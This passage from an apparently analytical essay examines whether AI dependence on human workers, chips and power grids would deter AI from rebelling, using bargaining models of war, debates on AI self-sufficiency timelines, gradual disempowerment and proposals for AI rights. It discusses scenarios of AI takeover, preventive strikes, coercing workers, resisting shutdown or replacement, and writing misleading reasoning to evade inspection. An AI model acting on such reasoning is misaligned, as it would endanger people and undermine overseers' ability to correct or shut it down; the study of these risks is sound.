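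The essay argues that even a very capable AI could not be sure it could do all these jobs itself until it tried, so it would be risking its future on skills it had never used. Robots with hands as good as ours would help, but they wouldn't be enough, since most people have good hands and still can't make a computer chip.

The AI could practise first. The essay predicts that people would notice, because an AI manufacturing semiconductors or maintaining its own grid is much easier to detect than one lying about its goals. This assumes that the practice would look suspicious. Cotra expects chip factories and their suppliers to race to automate their own work as soon as AI can do it, because that would be faster and cheaper. AI systems would then acquire the skills openly, on their owners' instructions. If she is right, watching for secret chip factories would provide little protection.

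An AI might also force or persuade the people with the right skills to keep working until it could replace them. According to the essay, this would be much harder than winning over a small, selected group, because workers all over the world would have to cooperate. But an AI that already managed the companies might only have to pay the workers. It would also have a reason to keep them alive and fairly content, a different danger from extinction that Mercatus Center's *The Big AI Risk We’re Not Talking About* calls domestication. On this view, an AI that wanted to last would know it needed people to fix broken cooling fans and cables chewed by squirrels, so it would reward human partners and make them dependent on it.

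The AI might not care whether it survives. The essay argues that an AI without long-term goals would also have less reason to seek control over resources, and so less reason to kill everyone. It accepts that an AI could still commit murder-suicide, as some people do. An agent that only aims to finish tonight's task loses nothing if the chip factories close next year. It is unlikely to plan the end of humanity, but its dependence on the supply chain gives it no reason to avoid smaller disasters, such as a blackout.

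A more ambitious objection is that AI could do without the present supply chain. In one scenario, everyone has died, but one AI as capable as a brilliant scientist is still running on a single chip, with a solar panel for power and two robots under its control. The robots collect more chips and panels from empty houses and data centres, and build more robots from scrap. Solar panels can last 30 years, and chips may last for decades if the AI keeps them cool and clean. In that time, the AI could learn to make chips with simpler, slower machines that no company would use today because each chip would cost too much to make.

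Sceptics argue that without people, power stations would break down within weeks and the AI would stop running. This is a good argument about AI that runs in large data centres, but not about AI on a chip with its own solar panel. At least one sceptic has conceded that such an AI could rebuild, though slowly and with difficulty.

Robots wearing out is a bigger obstacle. If a robot works for L months before it breaks beyond repair, and needs B months to build a new one, it leaves L/B successors, so the number of robots grows only if L is greater than B. A robot that lasts 12 months and needs 6 to build another leaves two successors. If it lasts only 3 months, it leaves half a successor on average, and a group of two would soon be gone. Robots that can repair one another last longer, but with only two at the start, one bad fall could end the recovery. The scenario also requires an AI of that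 ability to fit on one chip, while today's leading models each run on many. It suggests that AI could become self-sufficient with much less than the whole world economy, though the systems of 2026 could not do what it describes.

### Ten years or fifty

*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a 2026 debate between Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, about when AI will be able to manage without people. Cotra defines self-sufficient AI as AI systems with enough chips, factories, power and robots to keep copying themselves indefinitely even if everyone died. AI that knew how to repair power stations would not qualify if people still did the repairs, because there might be too few robots in place to save the grid if those people died.

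Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, and possible within five. Lee puts the chance of it arriving within 20 years at under 10 per cent. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

Another post in Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, explains how an industry can be highly automated and still depend on people. She calls machines "adequate" in an industry once they can produce anything there without people. Tractors and combine harvesters have multiplied what a farmer can grow, but if people stopped farming, the harvest would be zero. After adequacy comes parity, when losing the AI would reduce output more than losing the people would, and then supremacy, when output would rise if the people left. Cotra believes that AI research is already close to adequacy. She expects the production of AI, including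 chips and power stations, to reach it later, once AI systems have learned the physical skills and companies have built enough robots.

Much of the disagreement between Cotra and Lee is about robots' hands. Factories already make thousands of humanoid robots, perhaps tens of thousands, but the robots are not very useful. Cotra suspects that the main problem is the AI that controls them, in which case better AI could quickly make existing bodies useful. Lee thinks the bodies also need much improvement. A human hand has many touch sensors and can move very precisely, while a robot that dances well may still crush what it picks up. He concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most jobs if companies redesigned their machines, for instance with bigger knobs.

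Lee worries even more about repairs. A prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repair after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. Six years ago he reported on Starship's delivery robots, simple boxes on wheels that carried lunch to people. They worked well, and he expected to see them everywhere soon. The company has grown a lot, but its robots are still not everywhere, and he suspects that maintenance costs are part of the reason.

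The timeline depends heavily on how many robots are needed and how long they last. Suppose factories make 10,000 humanoid robots this year and double their output every year. They will have made 5 million by the end of the ninth year and 100 million during the fourteenth. If AI could manage with 5 million, Cotra's ten years would be plausible, but Lee has in mind 100 million or a billion. If each robot lasted only a week, there would not be 100 million working at once until the twentieth year, and the factories would then have to make more than 5 billion a year to keep the number steady.

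Lee and Cotra also disagree about how easily AI could replace workers' unwritten knowledge. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and the textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of workers in Taiwan know things like which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating the work would be profitable, and that more capable AI could also rediscover it through experiment. Lee isn't sure it would be profitable, because he supposes that chip factories have already automated most routine tasks and still need people mainly to fix machines. Cotra answers that demand for AI chips is growing faster than the factories can meet it, which gives companies a strong reason to remove any shortage of skilled workers.

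They also disagree about how many people a mostly automated system would need. Both accept tens of millions as a guess for today, though neither has counted. Cotra finds it plausible that millions of robots could one day do nearly all the work, with only thousands of people filling the gaps. Lee thinks the gaps are too many and too scattered for so few people. Someone has to climb telephone poles, crawl under floors to connect cables, and be at a particular mine in Chile when its machines fail. Even if robots did 99 per cent of each job, the last 1 per cent would require people almost everywhere.

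For the risk of rebellion, the number of workers AI needs may matter more than the date it becomes fully self-sufficient. AI that needed tens of millions of willing workers would have to keep much of society running. If it needed only a few thousand, Cotra warns, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough. The workers might not need much expertise either. Lee thinks AI could direct people through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them, though he hopes people would not put up with it.

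Lee bases his estimate on the record of earlier robots, while Cotra expects AI to become capable enough to break with that record. Recent progress in AI supports her view that robots will become more intelligent, but it is weak evidence about whether their motors will last longer. Both would change their minds if the cost and reliability of humanoid robots improved faster or slower than they expect. Cotra would also like someone to map every job in AI production and track how many people each one takes every year. This count would probably be more useful to a government than either forecast.

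### Losing influence without a revolt

Even if Lee is right and AI needs tens of millions of people for decades, it may not need everyone else. Fifty million people are less than 1 per cent of the world's population. Those workers would also need farmers, doctors and teachers, but AI could do some of that work. The need for human labour could therefore protect some people while leaving most unable to gain leverage by withholding their work.

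In *Position*, the conference version of *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, cultures and states serve people's interests partly because they need people's work and thinking. They argue that this reason weakens as AI replaces both.

Firms need workers, so they pay wages. People spend those wages, which gives firms a reason to make what people want. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, wages fall or disappear, and people without property lose their say over what the economy produces. AI may also take over business decisions. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests an earlier stage, in which people compete with teams of people and AI assistants. If the people in those teams let AI shape their judgements but still outperform everyone else, important work could drift away from human values while people officially remain in charge.

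The argument about culture is that, in the past, a belief that left its followers dead or unable to work tended to die out with them. This limit no longer applies once AI does the work and produces most of what people read and watch. A movement that harmed its human members could still be rich and productive, because it would not need their labour.

States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and this has given citizens ways to resist. A government that taxed a few AI companies and used AI for policing and administration could ignore a strike. The closest existing comparison is with countries that depend on oil revenue. Their governments need less tax from citizens, and many are authoritarian, although Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remains one. Politicians might stay in office but lose control if AI wrote the laws they passed and advised them on what those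 laws meant.

Each loss could make the others worse. People with no income have less influence over the state, and a state that does not need them has less reason to protect their income. However, Sienicki and Sienicki count disempowerment as permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of regaining influence.

### Who would lose power

The most detailed published criticism, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that wages may disappear but points out that people would still own the companies, land and machines. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the human owners. If AI systems earn wages, competition from new copies may push those wages down, and governments can tax whatever remains. The essay predicts that wealth will become very concentrated but that humans will still own it.

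Defenders of the original argument reply that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it. Someone who loses their savings today can go back to work, but someone who lives entirely on investments cannot if nobody needs human workers. Owners may also have little control over what they own. Britain's tax authority, for example, collects money in the King's name, but he does not decide how the government spends it. Other critics object that English kings lost their power through open conflict. Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and executed him, and a later revolution overthrew James II. The example shows that someone can keep a title after losing the power that came with it, but it is poor evidence that people can lose power without anyone noticing.

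The essay argues that people with money would still decide which cultural content succeeds. It adds that people harmed by AI-made entertainment would visibly do badly, and that others would copy those who were flourishing. But culture also shapes what people want, so if AI produces most of it, consumer demand is a weaker check than it appears. People would still own the AI systems, though, and could choose what to produce.

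The essay is most persuasive about the state. A few dozen people lead the most powerful governments and AI companies. If their AI systems are aligned, meaning here that the systems do what these leaders want and advise them truthfully, the leaders would learn that they were about to lose control. They would then have every reason to make a deal with one another to prevent it. The essay's rough guess is that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

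In a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a member of Kulveit's team says that loyal AI advisers might still fail to solve collective action problems, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. Countries in an arms race could each have a brilliant AI diplomat, and the diplomats might compete to make binding threats first instead of agreeing to disarm. He isn't certain, since he thinks this depends on whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone becomes more intelligent, and nobody has good evidence on that yet.

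*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also doubts that AI could stay slightly misaligned for long. People would assign millions of AI systems to research the flaw. Those systems would either be loyal enough to make progress or sabotage the work, and sabotage would make the danger an ordinary AI takeover. But the essay then describes a way the flaw might last. About 20 companies compete to sell AI, and customers prefer systems that flatter them and play down distant risks. People who want truthful AI can still buy it, but they become a shrinking minority. The essay says this scenario turned out to be more convincing than expected.

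The essay recommends leaving the problem until later, because a slow decline would give people time to understand it and capable AI to help them respond. It also argues that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be good, since people are often selfish and incompetent. Handing over decisions is reasonable when people can take them back. Waiting is riskier, because people may lose the means of taking decisions back during the decline.

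In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects on sociological grounds that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He also objects that they include only feedback that makes things worse. In the past, people have organised against technologies, governments have changed course and trends have reversed. Jedlička expects major social conflict over AI, possibly before the most advanced systems exist.

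Resistance of that kind would work best early on. Workers whom AI had already replaced would have even less to withhold than the air traffic controllers whom Reagan dismissed in 1981. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, uses a bargaining model to make the general point that, unless AI cares about people, they stay as well off as before only while it depends on them or they can harm its interests enough. People without jobs could still protest, vote or damage equipment, but a movement that waited until most people had lost their wages would have lost most of its power to strike, which is its strongest means of pressure.

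## Whether mutual dependence prevents conflict

Mutual dependence should lead people and AI systems to prefer a deal, but it may not prevent conflict. While AI still needs tens of millions of workers, and those workers need the services that AI runs, a fight would ruin much of what either side hoped to win. Wars between states also destroy much of what the states are fighting over, and states fight them anyway. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks how this can happen even when the leaders on both sides are rational.

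In Fearon's simplest example, two people can keep $100 if they agree on how to split it. Otherwise, each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum, with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each of them on average (half of $100, minus the $20), so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. The example assumes that they agree on the odds, do not prefer a gamble to a sure thing, and can divide the prize however they like. Fearon doubts that indivisible prizes explain many wars, since states can pay each other or trade one issue against another. He thinks wars are better explained by states hiding or misstating how strong or determined they are, or being unable to trust each other to keep a deal.

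Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies this reasoning to AI. Suppose people and AI systems are in dispute over resources worth 1. If they go to war, people win everything with probability p, but the war destroys a share d of the resources. On average, people then get p(1 − d) and AI gets (1 − p)(1 − d). People will accept any share from

p(1 − d) to 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)

because below the lower limit they would rather fight, and above the upper limit AI would. (Goldstein's text gives the upper limit as (1 − p)(1 − d), which is what the other side gets from war.)

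The gap between the two limits, which is the room for a deal, equals d, the share that war would destroy. If each side has an even chance of winning and war would destroy 20 per cent, people's share can be anything from 40 to 60 per cent. If dependence raises the destruction to 60 per cent, because a war would stop both the power stations and the chip factories, the range widens to between 20 and 80 per cent. This is the most precise form of the sceptics' argument, and it is correct but incomplete.

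The wider range also includes worse deals for people, who would now accept 0.2 rather than fight. Fearon's version of the model shows this more clearly because it gives each side its own cost of war. Suppose the odds are even and war would cost people 0.5 but AI only 0.1. The possible deals would then give people between 0 and 0.6. That range is as wide as when war destroyed 60 per cent, but people might end up with nothing. One-sided dependence can prevent a war just as well as mutual dependence, by giving one side the leverage to make the other surrender.

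### When one side's dependence will end

The calculation changes if both sides know that AI will soon stop needing people. Suppose the two sides divide resources worth 1 in each of ten rounds. If they fight in the first round, people have a 50 per cent chance of winning, and the war destroys 60 per cent of the resources in every round. From the second round on, AI would have a 90 per cent chance of winning and would lose nothing by fighting, because it could maintain itself.

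| | People's average share if they fight now | People's share if they keep the peace |
|---|---|---|
| First round | 0.2 | At most 1 |
| Nine later rounds | 1.8 | At most 0.9 |
| Total | 2.0 | At most 1.9 |

In each later round, war no longer causes any losses, so only one deal is possible, and it gives people at most 0.1. Even if AI gives them everything in the first round, they do better on average by attacking.

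Such a war would leave the two sides a total of 4.0 over the ten rounds, while peace would leave them 10. If AI could bind itself to give people 0.3 in every round, people would get 3.0 and AI 7.0, and both would be much better off than after a war. But once AI can win without losses, it has no reason to keep giving people more than 0.1. Fearon calls this a commitment problem and argues that it makes preventive war rational, which the change in power alone would not. He quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor as saying that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

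The result depends on assuming that all ten rounds count equally, that damage from war is permanent, that the winner keeps everything that remains, and that people know when the change will come. It also assumes that after the change, no law, concern for people or remaining need for them restrains AI. If AI cared enough about people to leave them 0.2 a round, they could get 2.8 by keeping the peace and would have no reason to attack.

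The payoffs from attacking and keeping the peace are also close. If war now would destroy 70 per cent instead of 60, attacking would bring people only 1.5, less than they could get from peace. So greater dependence in the present still protects both sides. A longer future makes attacking more attractive. With 20 rounds, attacking brings 4.0 and peace at most 2.9, because one round of high payoffs under peace cannot make up for so many low ones.

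The speed of a shift in power also matters. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) traces several kinds of war to large, rapid shifts. Suppose war stays as destructive as it is now, but people's chance of winning it falls from 0.5 to 0.1. If the whole fall comes after the first round, people can count on only 0.04 in each of the nine later rounds, since that is all they could get by fighting. Adding at most 1 for the first round gives 1.36, less than the 2.0 from attacking now. If the fall is instead spread evenly over the nine later rounds, people who wait one round still have a 0.46 chance of winning a war, which is worth about 1.64 over the remaining rounds. They could then get up to 2.64 by waiting, so they do not need to attack.

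Goldstein expects AI's power to grow quickly as developers use more computing power and AI helps to improve AI. He cites evidence that larger models sometimes gain abilities suddenly. These are good reasons to expect fast progress in software, but companies would still need years to build the robots and factories that self-sufficient AI requires. The shift in power might therefore be slow enough for bargaining to work, even if AI systems improve suddenly.

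If people attacked preventively, they would do it through a general shutdown while AI still needed human workers and was least able to resist. Goldstein points out that AI, as the rising side, may foresee this and strike first. But neither side knows when AI will become self-sufficient. Someone who agrees with Lee that this is probably 50 years away has little reason to risk a ruinous shutdown now, while someone who agrees with Cotra has much more.

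Some deals are particularly hard to reach because they would themselves shift power. Goldstein's examples are an off switch and a right for AI to improve itself. An AI that accepted an off switch would be weaker in every later dispute. Goldstein compares bargaining over such deals to the 1967 dispute over the Golan Heights, where whoever held the high ground would gain a military advantage. Rebuilding a grid's manual control room would similarly strengthen people's position for years.

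### When each side misjudges the other

Fearon's two people can also fail to agree if both are too confident. If each is certain of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no split of $100 can give both that much. Dependence helps here too, by raising the cost of fighting. If fighting cost each person $60 instead of $20, each would settle for $40, and they could reach a deal even though both were certain of winning.

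In 1904, Russian leaders were almost sure they would win a war with Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at 50 per cent. Japan knew much more about both armies, but it could not correct the Russians' mistake. They had no reason to believe its claims, and showing them how it planned to win would have made winning harder. An AI system that could seize a power grid would face the same difficulty. It could prove its strength by explaining how it would break in, but engineers would then fix the vulnerability.

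Goldstein thinks that people and AI are unusually likely to disagree about who would win a war between them. No such war has happened, and test scores cannot be converted into a probability of victory. Developers cannot fully explain how their systems reach decisions, and the systems may behave differently in unfamiliar conditions. People and AI may also draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Some leaders may be so sure that AI is only a tool that they never consider bargaining with it.

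The comparison with states partly weakens his argument, though. AI developers routinely test a model in thousands of simulated situations and read its private reasoning, which no government can do with an enemy. But this advantage could shrink as models improve, because a system that expects inspection may write misleading reasoning.

Both sides could also misjudge how much they need each other. A government might believe that its retired dispatchers could run the grid again within a day, and an AI system might believe that it could keep chip factories running without their engineers. If each side underestimates its dependence, each will expect to lose little in a war, and mutual dependence may not deter them, even if their actual losses would be much larger.

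### Keeping a conflict limited

Once a conflict starts, the two sides may still want to limit it. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that they can often do this without a formal agreement, by not crossing a line that both find obvious, such as a river, a national border or the first use of nuclear weapons. He called such lines focal points. China and the United States fought each other in the Korean War, but not on their own territory.

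In Goldstein's model, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. A side therefore does better by holding back only if the other is more than 50 per cent likely, in its view, to do the same. Focal points matter because they make each side more confident about what the other will do.

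Many of the usual focal points depend on the two sides being alike. An army spares its enemy's cities partly to protect its own, but AI systems may have no cities or civilians, and their data centres may stand inside human cities. Hospitals are an obvious thing to spare, but if an AI system that controlled a grid offered to keep their power on, it is unclear what people would spare in return. Goldstein suggests creating similarities, for example by separating civilian from military AI systems or giving AI a territory of its own, perhaps Antarctica.

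He may be too pessimistic about this problem. Fearon, discussing a similar game between states, doubts that two parties would have much trouble reaching the better outcome if coordination were the only obstacle, because they could talk. AI systems can talk to people, so they could propose a line and explain it. Getting each side to believe the other would be harder, because of the commitment problem.

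### Where the model stops applying

Goldstein limits his analysis to AI roughly as powerful as humans. Much weaker systems cannot resist effectively, and much stronger ones have no need to bargain, just as people do not negotiate with ants before stepping on an anthill. Under the formula, peace with a much stronger AI is still possible, but people would get little from it. If people have a 1 per cent chance of winning and war would destroy 1 per cent of the resources, the possible deals give people between about 1 and 2 per cent of the resources.

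In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) classify today's AI systems as low in power because people can reliably control them, and say that GPT-4's owner could turn it off instantly. But the owner would be much less free to do so if a country's payments depended on the model. Dependence can therefore give a system bargaining power even if the system becomes no more intelligent.

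Within its limits, the model can show whether a deal exists but cannot predict whether the parties will find it. Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) argues that the conditions Fearon identifies are necessary for war but not sufficient. Rivals with plenty of reasons to fight may never do so, and explaining why a particular dispute became a war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. Even if every number in the ten-round example were right, the example would show only that a motive for attack exists, not that an attack will happen.

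### Rights and trade as a reason for peace

Salib and Goldstein propose to make peace more valuable by letting AI systems trade. They would give the systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies already can. The proposal concerns future systems that can plan for themselves and have goals somewhat different from people's.

The model is based on present law, under which an AI system is its owner's property. If a system's goals overlap with its owner's by 40 per cent and a replacement's would overlap by 80 per cent, the owner will replace it. A system that can foresee this has a reason to stop the owner and anyone who would help the owner. The model also counts switching a system off or retraining it as an attack by people.

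In their illustrative payoffs, each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with 1,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off than if neither had attacked. Threatening to punish the AI system does not help, since it already expects its owner to shut it down.

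In Salib and Goldstein's model, giving an AI system a right not to be switched off can prevent conflict. The system obeys for a payoff of 1,500, and people get 3,500 from its labour. But this result depends on the payoffs assumed. If a one-sided attack brought 3,999 instead of 5,000, the system would need more than 1,000 to obey, while people would prefer to leave it alone unless they could give up less than 999, so no split would satisfy both. People could also withdraw the right later, and would have a reason to, because it reduces their own payoff.

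A contract in which humans and AI systems promise not to attack each other would be unenforceable, because if one side destroyed the other, nobody would be left to sue. Small contracts avoid this problem. People might provide computing time in exchange for a cancer cure, and a court could make either side pay damages if it broke the agreement. Each exchange leaves both sides better off, and Salib and Goldstein argue that over many years the gains from trade will far exceed anything either side could seize by force.

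Suppose trade brings each side 100 a year (an invented figure) for as long as neither attacks. After 20 years, peace is worth 5,000 to each, the same as a successful surprise attack. After 40 years it is worth 7,000, so attacking is no longer always the better choice. But a side that expects an attack still gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by waiting. With 40 years of trade ahead, each side should keep the peace if it thinks the other is at least one-third likely to do so. Trade removes greed as a reason to attack, but some of the fear of being attacked remains.

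Fearon gives a reason to doubt that repeated dealings can secure peace. He imagines two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back. Neither can deter the other by threatening to retaliate, however long they expect to be neighbours, because the victim would be dead. The objection is decisive against a peace that relies on retaliation but weaker against one that relies on trade, because a gunslinger who earns his living from his neighbour may not want to shoot him at all. Peace through trade therefore depends on whether trading with people is worth more to AI than everything it could take from them.

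Salib and Goldstein argue that people may have something to sell even when AI is better at every task, because of comparative advantage. Suppose an AI system can either earn £1,000 from research or do 20 repairs in an hour, and a person can do two repairs an hour. Ten hours of human work would free one hour of the system's time for research, so the system could pay people anything less than £100 an hour and still gain.

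This assumes that the system's time is scarce. If it could run another copy of itself for £5 an hour, the copy would do the 20 repairs for £5, and the person's two repairs would be worth 50 pence. Electricity and chips would then be scarce, and people use electricity too. Comparative advantage ensures that trade is worth something, but AI could still gain by taking the land and electricity that support people if these were worth more to it than people's work.

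Enforcement is another weakness. Contracts work because the state backing the courts is stronger than the parties. If AI became able to ignore the courts, people would have to rely on its interest in further trade. Salib and Goldstein think that gains from trade can overcome the problem of changing power, because both sides benefit from keeping those gains. The ten-round example supports this only in part. If the loss of trade meant that a later war would destroy 5 per cent of the resources, people could get up to 0.145 in each later round. They need a little over 0.11 for peace to be better than an immediate attack, so a deal is now possible. But they could count on only 0.095, and would have to trust AI to give them the rest.

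Property rights might also help AI systems stop depending on humans sooner, since a system with its own money could buy robots and power stations. Salib and Goldstein accept that these rights would not solve every problem, and they discuss adding legal duties for AI. They also concede that a ban on building such systems might be wise if governments could enforce it.

Some writers would instead design AI to stay dependent on people. In one version, the system forgets everything at the end of each session, and people keep the records it needs to continue. The Hugging Face agents managed to leave notes for later agents, so this design would work only if people controlled every place where a system could write. It would also have to compete with AI sold by companies that let their systems remember their work.

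### Whether trade has kept states at peace

In *The Great Illusion* (1910), the British journalist Norman Angell argued that conquest was no longer profitable, because modern wealth depended on credit and trade that an invader would destroy. Four years later, Britain and Germany went to war, though each was among the other's most important trading partners. Angell had said that war was futile, though people often remember him as having said it was impossible. The ruin that followed was consistent with his argument.

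The outbreak of war in 1914 is evidence against the stronger claim that large expected losses are enough to prevent war. Fearon attributes the war partly to deception. Germany's chancellor hid how firmly his government supported Austria and pretended to go along with British proposals for mediation, so the British foreign secretary may not have seen the need for a clearer warning until 29 July. Some historians also think Germany wanted to fight before Russia grew stronger. Both of Fearon's explanations for war probably applied in 1914, and trade did not remove either cause.

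A single war cannot show whether trade usually reduces conflict, so political scientists have compared thousands of pairs of states. In *The Classical Liberals Were Right* (1997), John Oneal and Bruce Russett studied the years 1950 to 1985 and found fewer military disputes between states when trade with each other made up a larger share of their national income. They used the figure for the less dependent state in each pair, reasoning that it was freer to start a fight. A pair therefore scores low on this measure if one state barely depends on the trade, even if the other's whole economy relies on it.

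Katherine Barbieri's *Economic Interdependence: A Path to Peace or a Source of Interstate Conflict?* (1996) found a different result for 1870 to 1938. Low to moderate interdependence seemed to make disputes less likely, but extensive interdependence made them more likely, whether or not the two states depended on each other equally. States with close ties have more to quarrel about, and may resent relying on each other.

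The two studies cover different periods and measure dependence differently. Barbieri used a partner's share of a country's total trade, while Oneal and Russett used trade with that partner as a share of national income. If a country has an income of 100 and total trade of 4, half of it with one neighbour, its dependence on that neighbour is 50 per cent by Barbieri's measure and 2 per cent by Oneal and Russett's. Oneal and Russett's measure is closer to what a society would lose if the trade stopped, although neither measure accounts for how quickly a country could find another supplier. Causation may also run from conflict to trade, because states that expect to fight tend to trade less beforehand.

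Dale Copeland offers a way to reconcile such results in *Economic Interdependence and War*, a 1996 article that he later expanded into a book. He argues that dependence encourages peace only while a state expects trade to continue. If the state expects its partner to cut it off, the same dependence gives it a reason to attack before it grows weaker. Japan bought most of its oil from the United States, which cut off supplies in the summer of 1941. Japanese leaders could see their reserves running down, and in December they attacked Pearl Harbor and moved to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. Japan's aims in China had led to the embargo, so dependence was not the only cause, but it put pressure on Japan to act before its oil ran out.

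Copeland's theory most closely matches the ten-round example, in which people fight because they expect AI to stop needing them. The theory suggests that the current volume of trade between people and AI would be a poor predictor of how long peace would last.

### How far AI systems resemble states

States differ from AI systems in ways that affect both the size of the danger and how far this evidence applies. A defeated state usually survives, as Germany did after both world wars, so it can hope to trade again. Salib and Goldstein assume that people and AI would each try to disable the other permanently, which makes fear a stronger motive than it is in most wars. States also rarely go from heavy dependence on a partner to none within a few years, but Cotra thinks AI could do roughly that.

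Other differences make war less likely. Developers can retrain an AI system to change its goals, sometimes without its resistance, whereas a state cannot rewrite its enemy's goals. AI systems also belong to rival companies and may share no interests. Goldstein replies that they would not need a government to fight, because they could start with small joint actions, such as strikes at the companies that use them, and build up from there. However, even the Hugging Face agents never had to keep cooperating through a long dispute, as states do.

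The research on trade applies much more directly to people who depend on one another's AI. After the American government cut foreigners off from Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a country that ran its grid or payments on an American model would have had reason to expect it might lose access again. If Copeland is right, that expectation could make the country more hostile even while the service was working, and the dispute could become dangerous without any AI system having aims of its own.

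## What makes a dependent society less vulnerable

A country that could run its grid without American AI for a few months would be harmed less by another order like the one that withdrew Fable 5, and so would have less reason for hostility. The same ability would help if the AI broke down, if its owner tripled the price, or if it refused an instruction. A government can therefore reduce dependence without first deciding which of these dangers is most likely.

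### Limits on what AI may control

An operator can slow the growth of reliance by deciding in advance which actions an AI system may take. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US cybersecurity agency CISA with partners in six other countries, covers AI in the computers that run physical equipment. It advises operators to limit AI's active control of that equipment unless a person takes part in the decision, and says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

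A limit is most reliable when simple equipment enforces it. Sharma and Pursiainen cite an international technical report that covers the use of non-AI safety devices around AI-controlled machinery. A pressure valve, for example, can protect a pipe whatever instruction the AI sends to the pump.

Setting the right limit is difficult. Suppose a dispatch system is allowed to raise a power station's output by at most 5 per cent every ten minutes. Twelve steps would raise it by about 80 per cent in two hours, so engineers would need to cap the total increase as well. But a cap that is sensible in an ordinary week may stop the AI from responding to a sudden freeze, when its help is most needed. Managers will then be tempted to raise the cap. Requiring a person's approval can also fail, because a tired operator may approve whatever the AI recommends.

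### Practised manual operation

The 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid is good evidence that people can restore a service whose computers have failed. On 23 December, attackers cut off the power at three regional distribution companies. This affected about 225,000 customers, according to SANS, a security training organisation, and E-ISAC, an information-sharing centre for North American electricity companies.

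Hunton's *NERC Report Highlights Lessons Learned from Ukraine Electric Utility Cyber Attack*, a law firm's summary, says the attackers began studying the Ukrainian utilities' systems about six months before the attack, which they carried out within half an hour. They also wiped computers and flooded a call centre with calls so that customers could not report the outage, according to CCDCOE's *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)*, a case summary from a cyber defence centre in Estonia. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* says the US government later attributed the attack to hackers working for the Russian state.

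Crews went to the substations and restored power by hand within several hours, but the companies took much longer to recover their control systems. Two months after the attack, American investigators said that all three companies were still working under constraints, according to Tripwire's *U.S. ICS-CERT Confirms Cyber Intrusions Behind Ukraine Power Outages* (2016).

The case supports keeping manual skills, but the crews had an easier task than they would after losing an AI system that dispatches a whole grid. They mainly had to reconnect substations, which the rest of the grid could still supply. They didn't have to forecast a country's demand or decide how much each power station should produce.

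Manual work also takes much longer when many sites are disconnected at once. If ten crews each need an hour to reach and reconnect a substation, they can restore 30 substations in three hours, but 600 would take them 60 hours.

Practising manual operation can give up only a small part of the money that AI saves. Suppose an AI system saves a water company £3 million a year on electricity. Running the pumps by hand for one day a month would lose about £100,000 of that. Employing 12 extra trained operators at £60,000 each would cost £720,000 a year, so wages are the larger expense and the one managers are more likely to cut.

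CISA also recommends teaching staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses. These checks keep staff using some of their knowledge of the plant between the days when they run it by hand. Manual practice can still leave staff unprepared if the company always schedules it for quiet periods with its best operators on duty.

### Different suppliers and different kinds of backup

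A second supplier protects a utility against a failure at the first and reduces the first supplier's leverage. The utility has to pay for two contracts, connect two systems and train people on both. It also has to give the second system real work, because a backup that nobody uses may no longer accept current data when the utility needs it.

Two suppliers may still fail together. They may rent computers from the same cloud company or have built their products on the same underlying model. A government may order both to stop. The second supplier may be the backup for every other utility too, and have too little capacity to serve them all. The two best products may make many of the same mistakes.

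A utility can find out some of this before it buys. *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure*, a paper from the British trade body techUK, notes that most infrastructure organisations buy AI rather than build it, which makes the purchase a good time for checks. CISA suggests asking vendors where they host their models, whether the product can work without a constant internet connection, and whether the operator can disable its AI features. A product that works offline would give a utility time to find a replacement, as the Pentagon had in its dispute with Anthropic.

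For many jobs, the best backup may be an old program that follows fixed rules written by engineers. It would be less accurate than a second AI model, but much less likely to share the first model's mistakes. The backup fails if nobody has updated it to include the newest power station, or if its licence check runs on the cloud service that has gone down.

### Isolation, stocks and spare capacity

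Isolation stops a failure or an intruder from passing between systems. CISA prefers that a plant push data out to the AI, with no standing connection back in. The AI can recommend a new pump setting, but a person has to enter it, which is too slow for a controller that must react within seconds. Isolation also fails if a contractor leaves a remote connection open for repairs, and it doesn't protect against bad advice that a person accepts.

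Cutting links between regions also stops them from helping each other. In Korkali and colleagues' model of the Polish grid, connections to a control centre usually stopped more cascading failures than they started. An operator may therefore do better with links that it can cut in an emergency than with no links. Each region then needs enough power stations and trained staff to manage alone after a cut.

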